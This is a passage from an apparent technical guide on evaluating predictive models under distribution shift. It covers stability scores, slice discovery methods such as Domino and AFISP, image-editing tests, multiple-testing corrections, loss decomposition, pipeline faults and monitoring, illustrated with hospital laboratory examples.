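The evaluator can also let only one feature change and find the smallest change that raises the model's error to a chosen limit. With a limit of 40%, the indicator for "American Indian" was among the features to which the income models were most sensitive. The neural network was about 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training aimed at the "American Indian" indicator raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. In the COVID-19 data, the models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but its F1 scores, which also reflect how well a model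 identifies the rarer outcome, were low for both groups. It tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old regardless of their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group improved the F1 scores substantially.

The distances in this method depend on the units of the features. Many features in these datasets are categories coded as 0 or 1, and gradient steps can give them values such as 0.3, which no real person has. The evaluator also has to set the relative penalties for moving and reweighting data. The method was meant to avoid choosing the size of a change, but experts may find these two numbers just as hard to judge.

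### Whether a stability score is easier to interpret

Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to an argument about smoking. Researchers accepted that smoking causes lung cancer partly because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain the association. That argument worked because scientists could judge the required influence, but a clinician has no comparable way to judge a figure like 0.074 nats.

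In *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability*, a preprint on hypothesis testing, Hait (2026) makes the general point that the distance to failure does not indicate how likely the failure is. No minimum distance suits every problem, and the distance is useful only in units with a scientific meaning. Past differences between hospitals might seem to provide a scale for judging it. The table gives the distances for the testing policies used in earlier examples.

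| Policy | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Distance in nats | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | 20% | 70% | 0.008 | 24% |
| Hospital C | 35% | 80% | 0.014 | 25% |
| Hospital D | 15% | 55% | 0.058 | 30% |
| Nearest policy with 40% error | 42% | 52% | 0.074 | 40% |
| Worst policy in the last expert round | 11% | 49% | 0.10 | 31% |
| Smallest uniform change with 40% error | 4% | 25% | 0.34 | 40% |
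| Universal testing | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 38% |

Under the nearest harmful policy, doctors would be only slightly more likely to test sick patients than healthy ones. No hospital on record selects patients so poorly, but the model looks close to failure because Hospital D is almost as far from the original as this policy is. The policy that the experts accepted is further away and much less harmful. Universal testing, which some hospitals might well adopt, is 11 times as far away and still within the limit.

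The evaluator should therefore show experts the nearest harmful policy itself, as in the earlier expert rounds. As in those rounds, there is a risk that repeated narrowing will make any model pass.

Stability scores are often more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone, because a comparison doesn't require deciding whether a score of 0.074 is large. But the ranking can depend on which changes the evaluator allows. If the testing policy can change in any way, the version of the laboratory model with its cut-off at 0 is more stable than the existing model, with a score of 0.10 nats against 0.07. If only uniform changes are plausible, it is less stable, because its error rate reaches 40% at δ = −1.77, while the existing model's reaches 40% at δ = −2.12.

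## Searching for harmful shifts nobody has listed

In every method so far, someone has to decide what may change. Experts can overlook a harmful change because they have never seen it or because the records have no variable for it. Search algorithms can generate possible changes for experts to consider. Some look for groups of cases on which the model does badly, some create cases missing from the data, and some use language models to suggest or describe failures.

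Two of the earlier searches partly solve this problem. The worst-case subpopulation is a weighted list of patients, and a clinician can't tell from the list whether such patients will become more common. The CelebA search found changes that people can interpret, but only in attributes the researchers had already recorded.

### Slice discovery step by step

A slice is a describable group of cases, such as patients over 80 without a recorded lab test. In a table, an algorithm can look for slices by trying combinations of values. A folder of photographs has no column for "taken at night", so the algorithm has to find the group and also work out what its members share. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps:

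1. Turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The network that does this has learned from images paired with text, so an image and a fitting description get similar lists.
2. Sort the images into slices with a mixture model. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in each slice and subtract the average for the slice's most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, choose the one whose embedding best matches the difference.

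For an image with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, the mixture model in step 2 maximises the sum over all images of the logarithm of

Σⱼ P(slice j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

With γ = 0, the slices would contain images that look alike, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. A larger γ favours slices of images with the same kind of error. For example, if a bird detector has learned to rely on the sky, one slice might contain pictures of empty sky in which the model detects a bird.

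Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method on 1,235 problems they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did badly on a known slice because the slice was rare, its labels were often wrong, or the model could rely on an attribute that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found 36% of the known slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

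Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known failures. When a misleading attribute caused the failures, its mixture model did worse than grouping images by true label and prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

### Later methods and their scores

Newer algorithms do better on similar tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports more accurate results than earlier methods on 886 public problems. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin", then uses them to predict the label. The algorithm groups only the misclassified images by their predicted concepts and reports the concepts that most strongly define each group.

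The table shows what share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to the known slice, averaged over the known slices in each dataset.

| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 5% | 22% | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| Celebrity faces | 0% | 49% | 55% | 63% | 92% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 20% | 83% | 60% | 70% | 82% |
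| Pairs of handwritten digits | 5% | 17% | 50% | 44% | 95% |

CB-SLICE had an advantage because its concept lists included the attributes that defined the known slices, such as the background of the bird pictures. The results show that it can pick out the relevant attribute from a list, but an evaluator looking for unlisted failures may not have that attribute on the list. The score also uses only the best match for each known slice, so returning many misleading slices as well doesn't lower an algorithm's score.

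Some slices that matched no known failure were still informative. In the digit data, the model regularly read a "3" on the right as a "2". In the bird data, it was correct on about 80% of land birds pictured on water, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One slice of misclassified land birds also had the concept "medium size", and about 94% of birds with that concept were water birds.

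### Whether people interpret slices correctly

An algorithm usually shows its user a set of images, and the user has to decide what is wrong with the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users decide correctly. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each set, the students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

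Descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random sets of misclassified photographs. Only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant. All three students who saw the same slice agreed on its description in just 25% of cases.

A description that fits the slice well is no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains in snow and 30% of all other trains. An algorithm can still collect 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed the train, and anyone who looks at them will blame the snow. The evaluator should therefore measure the loss on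 all the cases that fit the description, including those the algorithm left out.

### Turning a slice into a shift

A slice with a high loss becomes a problem for deployment if it makes up more of the cases at the new site. If the slice's share of cases is p, the average loss is

p · L_in + (1 − p) · L_out,

where L_in is the average loss inside the slice and L_out the average loss outside it. If the share rises to q and both losses stay the same, the average loss changes by

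(q − p) · (L_in − L_out).

Suppose that, in the laboratory example, untested patients over 80 make up 10% of all patients and 43% of them are sick. The model predicts "healthy" for everyone without a test, so it errs on 43% of this slice. It errs on 23% of the other patients and 25% overall. If the slice grows to 30% of patients, the overall error rate rises by 4 percentage points, to 0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 23% = 29%. The slice would have to grow to 85% of patients before the overall error rate reached 40%.

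*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies this kind of change, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares differ. In one simulation, two of four groups made up 90% of the data given to a pretrained tabular model. On test data where all four groups were equally common, the model's accuracy was about 66% on average but only 31% on the worst group. By the formula, if that group's share doubled from 25% to 50%, average accuracy would fall to about 54%. When the groups are unlabelled, Kim and colleagues cluster the model's embeddings and treat the clusters as groups. An evaluator could do the same, but would still have to find out what the members of each cluster have in common before asking whether the clusters' shares could change.

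### Searching hospital records

The features in hospital records already have names, but they form too many combinations to review by hand. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, AFISP, that produces a short list of them. AFISP finds the worst-case subpopulation, as in the sepsis study, and then learns simple rules that distinguish its members from other patients.

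The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. The model was trained on one hospital's data, and they evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from five hospitals in the same network. They chose 91 features that could define a subgroup, including more than 80 medical conditions, age, sex and the circumstances of admission. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986. They set the lowest acceptable value at 0.944, the AUROC of a baseline model, and the model fell below it on the worst 10% of encounters.

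A rule-learning algorithm then described that 10% with rules that combined up to three features. The researchers kept the rules whose subgroups had an AUROC significantly below 0.944 and a large enough difference in loss, which left 13 subgroups. The AUROC was 0.81 for the 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, 0.91 for the 1,361 with sepsis and 0.93 for the 3,035 who came from a nursing facility.

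For comparison, an algorithm called Slice Finder exhaustively searched 34,716 subgroups defined by at most two features. It flagged 748, including all 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 described nearly the same patients, so AFISP's shorter list is much easier for an expert to review. AFISP's list is also repetitive, since eight of its 13 subgroups involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure.

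The short list misses some subgroups. In 50 simulated datasets, the researchers planted a subgroup with unreliable labels. Slice Finder found it 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the planted subgroup should have been easy to find, because it contained a quarter of all cases, there were only ten features to search, and each of its labels had a 50% chance of being flipped. A rare subgroup with a moderately high loss would be harder to detect.

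The evaluator can't put these AUROC values into the formula for a change in shares and needs an average loss for each subgroup instead. AUROC compares pairs of patients, and when a subgroup grows, so does the number of pairs with one patient inside it and one outside. A low AUROC, like a high loss, may also mean only that the cases are hard. Among patients who all have sepsis, for example, those who will deteriorate look more like those who won't.

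### Generating cases that the data lack

Image generators can produce cases outside the support of the data, which no search through existing records can do. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automate the process for photographs:

1. A captioning model describes a test image in words.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as a painting instead of a photograph.
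3. A filter removes any edit too close in meaning to the correct label, so that the label still applies.
4. An image generator edits the picture to match the new caption, and another filter checks that the image changed in the way the caption did.
5. The evaluator runs the model on the original and edited images and calculates the fall in accuracy for each type of edit.

Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly recognises a dog sled but is highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs. A language model generated the change of breed as one of many variations, so nobody had to suspect it in advance. They also report that, across many ImageNet models, such variations lowered accuracy more, and more consistently, than other ways of altering the images. A large fall in accuracy doesn't validate the method by itself, because a generator that spoils the images would also cause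 one.

*Dataset Interfaces* (2023) covers the case where the user names the change, such as putting a dog on a beach. It requires the generated images to show the requested change and to keep the object as it appears in the original data. It also requires the generator to be fast enough for many classes and settings. The evaluator should check the first two requirements by eye on a random sample of images, because an image that fails either one doesn't test the model on the requested change alone.

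Unwanted changes are harder to see in medical images. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model that detects collapsed lungs was really detecting the chest drains used to treat them. One test is to edit an X-ray to remove the collapse but keep the drain. But drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together in the image generator's training data, so the generator may remove the drain too. The model would then correctly report a healthy lung, and the evaluator would conclude that it doesn't rely on drains.

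Pérez-García and colleagues solve this with two masks, one marking the area to edit and the other marking the area to keep, such as the drain. After every editing step, the algorithm restores the kept area. The rest of the image can change slightly so that no sharp border appears around the edit. The method assumes that the disease and the features that accompany it mostly occupy different parts of the image.

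The model still reported a collapsed lung when the drain was in place and the collapse was gone. A COVID-19 classifier made a similar mistake after the researchers removed the signs of disease and left the markings that differed between hospitals. They also added abnormalities to healthy lungs, and another model then outlined the lungs incorrectly. This last test only works if the generator doesn't move the lungs, because the evaluator compares the model's outline with the original. LANCE moved the borders of the lungs, and another editing method, DiffEdit, left visible edges around its changes.

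Even a careful edit can leave unnoticed traces that affect the model. A simple control is to pass each image through the generator without asking for a change. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% on these copies and to 70% on the edited images, at most 14 of the 20 percentage points can be due to the requested change. Harder edits may leave more traces than easy ones, so the evaluator should look for real examples of the failure before relying on the figure. A hospital could check the chest-drain result on follow-up X-rays of patients whose lungs have re-expanded but who still have a drain.

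Generators are also limited by the range of their training data. Pérez-García and colleagues found that a generator produced artefacts when it edited images unlike those it was trained on. Generated images also don't show how common a new kind of case will be, so an expert has to supply that share. If a model errs on 25% of the original cases and 60% of the new ones, its overall error rate will be 28.5% when the new cases make up 10% of the total and 42.5% when they make up half.

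### Language models that describe failures

More recent methods also use language models to help explain why a model fails. *VISLIX* (2025) uses them to write free-form summaries of the errors in a slice, whereas Domino could only choose from a list of phrases. *CASPER* (2026) reviews such methods, including LADDER. For each class, LADDER compares the average embedding of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones and retrieves sentences that match the difference. It then uses similarity scores to estimate which images have each attribute, without hand labeling. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for errors on individual objects within an image and ranks cases by how well they match a hypothesis about the failure.

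Researchers have validated these methods mainly by checking whether the retrieved images belong to a known slice. HiBug2, a 2025 method that generates attributes for a dataset and then looks for combinations with many errors, scored between 20% and 60% on this measure in the table above. Such a score is weak evidence that the written explanation is right. Konforti and colleagues compared explanations for one slice of women whom a classifier had labelled as men. Bias-to-Text, a language-based method, attributed the errors to the word "native", and Domino attributed them to "man". The models that wrote these explanations had no access to the classifier's reasoning and may have added biases of their own.

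An evaluator can test an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If a language model suggests that a classifier fails on X-rays taken at the bedside, the evaluator can collect bedside X-rays and count the errors. Similarly, the evaluator has to turn the suggestion that night staff may order fewer tests into either a slice (patients admitted at night without a test) or a shift function that lowers the log-odds of a test at night. If the records don't include the time of admission, the evaluator can pass the suggestion to the experts but can't calculate its effect by reweighting.

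Language models that draft causal graphs tend to include too many arrows, and they may well suggest too many failures here. That is acceptable if the evaluator tests the suggestions on data, but each additional test makes it more likely that some result will look convincing by chance.

### False discoveries

Suppose an algorithm searches 1,000 separate groups of 100 patients, and the model's true error rate is 25% in every group. By chance, the observed error rate in the worst group will typically be about 40%. Someone who saw only that group would conclude that the model was unsafe for it, but the expected error rate in 100 new patients of the same kind would be 25%. If an evaluator tested all 34,716 slices in the hospital study at the usual 5% level, about 1,700 would appear significant even if the model did equally well on all of them.

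The AFISP study used the Holm–Bonferroni correction to guard against false discoveries when testing many subgroups. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. If the p-values are valid, the chance of even one false discovery is then at most 5%. But the researchers appear to have searched for the subgroups and tested them on the same patients, so the rules defining them had already been fitted to chance patterns in the data.

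Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the published intervals. For the 422 patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the limit of 0.944, yet the corrected p-value is below 0.0001. Subbaswamy and colleagues based each test on 100 bootstrap estimates, made by redrawing patients at random from the same subgroup. If the test treated these as 100 independent studies, the p-values would be far too small. Even so, the subgroups with the lowest AUROC are well below the limit, but those near it need confirmation.

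The safest remedy is to search on one sample and confirm on another:

1. Divide the data at random by patient, so that no patient appears in both parts.
2. Search the first part with any algorithm, as many times as necessary.
3. Choose a few candidates and write down an exact description of each one, along with the loss that would count as harmful.
4. In the second part, calculate the average loss for everyone who fits each description.
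5. Correct for the number of candidates tested in the second part.

Splitting the data reduces precision less than one might expect, because the test has to correct for far fewer candidates. Suppose a slice contains 800 patients and the evaluator wants to show that the slice's error rate is above 25%. If the search and the test both use all the data, the test must correct for 34,716 candidates, so the observed error rate must be at least 32%. If the evaluator splits the data in half and tests only ten candidates on the second half, the slice has only 400 patients there, but an observed error rate of 31% is enough.

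The split also works when nobody can count the candidates. A clustering algorithm effectively chooses among an enormous number of possible groups, and a language model may have evaluated candidates that don't appear in its output. Neither affects the test on the second sample, as long as nobody uses that sample to revise the descriptions. An evaluator who changes "over 80" to "over 75" after seeing the result needs a third sample to test the new description.

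Rare slices are the main difficulty. The smallest subgroup in the AFISP study had 306 patients, and half that number would give a very imprecise estimate. The evaluator can confirm such a slice by collecting more cases of that kind, which takes less work than enlarging the whole dataset. For images, the evaluator gathers new pictures that fit the slice's description without first looking at the model's predictions.

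An evaluator can also start by testing only whether any harmful subgroup exists. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this for models moved from one site to another. Before the test, an expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest increase in loss that would matter, so differences too small to act on don't raise an alarm. A single yes-or-no test also needs less data than identifying everyone in the affected subgroup. The test requires data from both sites, but an evaluator with data from only one can set the same two limits before searching for slices.

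### Whether the shift could happen

Testing on fresh data can confirm that the model does badly on a slice at the original hospital. Experts then have to judge whether that slice could become more common and what would cause the increase. The cause affects both the calculation and the plausibility of the shift.

In the earlier example, untested patients over 80 might rise from 10% to 30% of all patients. If this happens because a nursing home opens nearby and sends more patients like them, the formula applies and the error rate rises to 29%. The share could also reach 30% because a new guideline tells doctors to stop testing people over 80, but that would change who belongs to the slice. Suppose the guideline moves 20% of all patients from tested to untested, and 73% of them are sick, as among tested patients generally. The model erred on 24% of these patients when they had a test. Without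 one, it predicts "healthy" for all of them and errs on 73%. The overall error rate then rises by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 10 percentage points, to 35%.

Experts should also ask whether the attribute in the description causes the errors. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model performed considerably better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and the same happened with a second model. An evaluator who reweighted the data by race alone would predict better performance at a hospital with more Black patients. That prediction might be wrong if those patients had different characteristics from the few in the original sample.

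A slice can have a high loss because its recorded diagnoses are often wrong, so a clinician should review a sample of the records before anyone attributes the loss to the model. If the weakness is in the model, the developers can sometimes remove it. In the AFISP study, adding training data from the worst subgroup improved the model's performance on that subgroup and on patients overall.

As with the limits on δ, the experts should judge a shift before they see its effect on the loss, and the evaluator should record any they reject. A shift they accept can go through the same steps as one they had listed. For the testing guideline, the evaluator would use a shift function that applies only to patients over 80, or set those patients' testing rate to zero if the experts think it could fall that far.

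## Checking the result against real changes and reporting it

An evaluator who reports a worst-case loss assumes the robustness set contains whatever change occurs. Once the model is in use at a new hospital, the evaluator can check this by comparing the hospital's testing rates with the set's limits, and the model's error rate there with the worst-case loss. The sepsis comparison was such a check, though it covered only two hospitals. Researchers have collected many more real shifts in other fields, and these show which kinds of change a set has to allow. But the researchers didn't ask experts to set limits in advance, so the collections can't show how often a set would have been wide enough.

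### Which changes cause real losses

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used US census data and traffic records to study 169 cases in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points when the model was applied to a new setting, such as another US state. They divided each fall into a part due to changes in the features, P(X), and a part due to changes in the outcome given the features, P(Y | X). Changes in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the cases (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows the seven shifts they examined most closely.

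| Prediction task | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
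| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages among Californians. Among the real shifts, only the one across time came mainly from changes in the features. A single case can't establish that time and place differ in this way, but it is a reason not to base a new hospital's limits on changes over the years at the old one.

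Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y | X) changes so often because tables leave out variables that matter. Two people with the same census record may have different incomes because their local economies differ. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so this problem is less common with images.

Later studies agree, but they are not independent of the earlier work, and none of this research is evidence about hospital records. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), a version of the same work, Wang, Liu and colleagues cover eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions. They again find that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common, and that robust training methods do no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) considers 7,650 moves, but in three of the census datasets that Liu and colleagues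 had already used.

If hospitals are similar, an evaluation that lets only the features change will usually miss the main cause of a loss in performance. The evaluator can let P(Y | X) change too without assuming that the disease itself behaves differently. As in the laboratory example, a new testing policy is enough to change P(Y | X) for a model whose only inputs are orders and results.

### Splitting an observed loss into parts

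Liu and colleagues divided the losses using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method requires some cases from the new site with known outcomes, but fewer than training a new model would.

Write P for the original distribution and Q for the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at each site for cases with features x. These two losses are comparable only for cases that occur at both sites. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

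p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the features at the two sites. S gives most weight to cases that are common at both. The change in average loss is then

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The outer brackets measure the effect of a change in the cases, and the middle term measures the effect of the model performing worse on the same kinds of case.

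In the earlier hospital example, 80% of patients are under 65, and the model errs on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Suppose half of the patients at a second hospital are 65 or over, and the model errs there on 15% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. The shared distribution is 68% younger patients and 32% older ones.

| Mix of patients | Error rates within age groups | Overall error rate |
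|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | Original hospital | 14.0% |
| Shared | Original hospital | 16.3% |
| Shared | Second hospital | 22.9% |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 27.5% |

Of the 13.5 percentage point rise, 6.9 points (2.3 + 4.6) come from the larger number of older patients. The other 6.6 come from worse predictions for patients of the same age. Cai and colleagues caution that the split between the two outer terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is often best to add them together.

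When there are too many features to tabulate the groups, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict from the features which site a case came from. If the two samples are the same size, the evaluator then weights each case by its predicted probability of coming from the other site. A case that the classifier confidently assigns to its actual site therefore gets little weight.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y | X), and a new model that used education reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 66%. The method attributed most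 of the drop to kinds of people who were rare in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, reweighting the existing training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

### Using the parts to revise the robustness set

An evaluator can replace the features in the decomposition with any variables in the data, including the outcome, to check which mechanism changed. The table shows two ways to split the loss from universal testing in the laboratory example.

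| Groups defined by | Original hospital | Shared mix, original error rates | Shared mix, new error rates | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test order | 25% | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Test order and disease | 25% | 28% | 28% | 38% |

When groups are defined by test order alone, the whole increase appears in the middle step, as if the model had become less accurate on the same evidence. Adding disease to the group definition removes the middle step, because the error rate within each group hasn't changed. The frequency of disease hasn't changed either, so the evaluator was right to hold everything except test ordering fixed. However, the limits were too narrow, because the last expert round capped the overall testing rate at 70%. The next robustness set should include universal testing.

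If the middle step had remained large, the cause might have been an unrecorded factor or a change in a mechanism that the experts had marked as fixed, such as the laboratory's handling of samples. Either way, the evaluator would have to return to the causal graph, not just widen the limits on δ.

An average can also hide a large loss in one group. Singh and colleagues look for such groups with a two-stage test called SHIFT. The first stage is the yes-or-no test for harmful subgroups mentioned earlier, run separately for changes in features and changes in outcomes. The second stage checks which variables could explain the loss. For each variable or small set of variables, it estimates the loss that a change in those variables alone would cause, then tests whether any subgroup has a larger loss than that estimate. If the test finds none, the variables remain a possible explanation.

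That last rule needs care, because a small sample may fail to rule out wrong explanations. The first stage can also miss real harm. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, it detected a harmful change in outcomes 56% of the time and a harmful change in features 94% of the time. The best competing methods detected these changes 26% and 46% of the time, respectively.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicted public health insurance, first in Nebraska and then in Louisiana, a move also listed in the table of real shifts. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Both kinds of change had harmed some subgroup, so finding that one kind causes most of the average loss does not rule out harm from the other.

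In their second case, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test no longer showed significant harm from changes in the features.

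### Separating population changes from pipeline faults

A faulty extraction can look just like a change in patients or in medical practice. In the laboratory example, suppose the link to the laboratory system fails for a random half of the patients, who then appear in the data as untested. The recorded testing rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the model errs on 38% of patients. If doctors instead lower everyone's log-odds of a test until the rate is 25%, the model errs on 34%. Because the overall testing rate is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart, and only the first calls for a software repair.

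Leest and colleagues use the pipeline's logs to tell data faults apart from changes in the population. If the logs show that a join between two tables has failed for 25% of cases, the evaluator removes the fields lost in that join from a random 25% of older cases with known outcomes. The evaluator then reweights all the older cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, and runs the model on them. This estimates current performance before new outcomes arrive. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

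The researchers tried this on 12 of the 15 tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* and on data about cancelled music subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults. The population shifts were real, but the researchers simulated the faults. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for missing-data faults.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting alone | Reproducing the fault and the population change |
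|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift tasks | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for the F1 score on loan defaults, assuming no change gave a smaller error. Accounting for the population also improved estimates of the benefit of repairs in every comparison of average errors.

The size of a data fault is a poor guide to how much it harms the model. In a 12-week illustration with the music data, a failed join affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped the model very little. A changed payment code mattered more. In week 12, correcting out-of-date listening records would even have lowered the F1 score.

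The main experiments assume that someone has identified every fault correctly, which is optimistic. The reweighting also assumes that, among cases alike in the unaffected variables, the other features and the outcome are distributed as before. Evidence from census data suggests that this second assumption will often be false. In week 8 of the illustration, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the method missed the fall.

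In a worst-case evaluation, the evaluator should ask the people who maintain the records which faults are plausible and include those faults in the robustness set. A failed laboratory link, for example, can be simulated as easily before deployment as after it.

### Monitoring for harm

Many real shifts do little damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested tabular foundation models, which make predictions on a new table without further training, under 14 dataset shifts. It counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a cut-off based on sampling error. Seven shifts were harmful, lowering accuracy by 7.4 to 83.5 points. None of the other seven lowered it by more than 4.5 points, and two raised it, by 2.3 and 9.4 points.

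Several methods for detecting shifts could not tell harmful shifts from benign ones. D-MMD, a general test for differences between distributions, raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign shifts, including the one that improved accuracy by 9.4 points. The researchers' own detector did better overall, but it still raised an alarm at least 98% of the time on one benign shift. The even split between harmful and benign shifts results from the datasets they chose and doesn't estimate how often real shifts cause harm. "Benign" here only means below the statistical cut-off, and a hospital may still consider a fall of 4.5 points serious.

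Monitoring the loss itself is safer where outcomes are available. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small number of true labels in each period. Another model labels the remaining cases, and the true labels correct its average error. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus a chosen tolerance. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring continues.

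The worst-case loss is a natural basis for the tolerance. In the last expert round, the worst-case error rate was 31% and the original rate was 25%, so the tolerance would be 6 percentage points. If the evaluator had estimated the worst case correctly, an alarm would be strong evidence that conditions had moved outside the robustness set. The absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence that they had stayed inside it, because a shift outside the set can leave the loss low.

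Averaging over the whole period also makes the monitor slow to detect a change. If the error rate is 25% for ten months and then jumps to 38%, the average takes another nine months to pass 31%, even without allowing for sampling error. A hospital should therefore also watch the quantities its experts set limits on, such as testing rates, which it can count every week without waiting for diagnoses.

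### What the evaluation report should contain

A hospital can watch those quantities only if the evaluator has written them down. The table shows a possible report for the laboratory example, assuming the evaluator tested the model on 2,000 patients and the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 35%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | Disease affects the test order and the result; the order affects the result. |
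| Held fixed | The frequency of disease, and results given disease and test order. |
| Allowed to change | The log-odds of a test, by the same amount for every patient. |
| Limits | Overall testing rate between 30% and 70%. |
| Who set the limits | Names, roles and any stake in the model; whether they had seen a loss; the limits and result of all three rounds. |
| Worst shift | Tests fall from 27% to 11% of healthy patients and from 73% to 49% of sick ones. |
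| Worst-case loss | 31% of patients misdiagnosed (95% interval 28% to 34%), compared with 25% now. |
| Support | The data include tested and untested patients with and without the disease, but no children. |
| Not examined | A new laboratory, a change in the frequency of disease, unrecorded reasons for testing, failures in the records system. |
| Unsafe use | Hospitals that test patients regardless of suspected disease (38% to 50% error), or whose overall testing rate falls below about 23%. |

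The conditions for unsafe use extend beyond the experts' limits because a hospital considering the model may already be outside those limits. The 23% figure assumes that testing falls by the same log-odds for everyone. If doctors also became worse at selecting sick patients, the model would reach 35% error after a smaller fall in testing.

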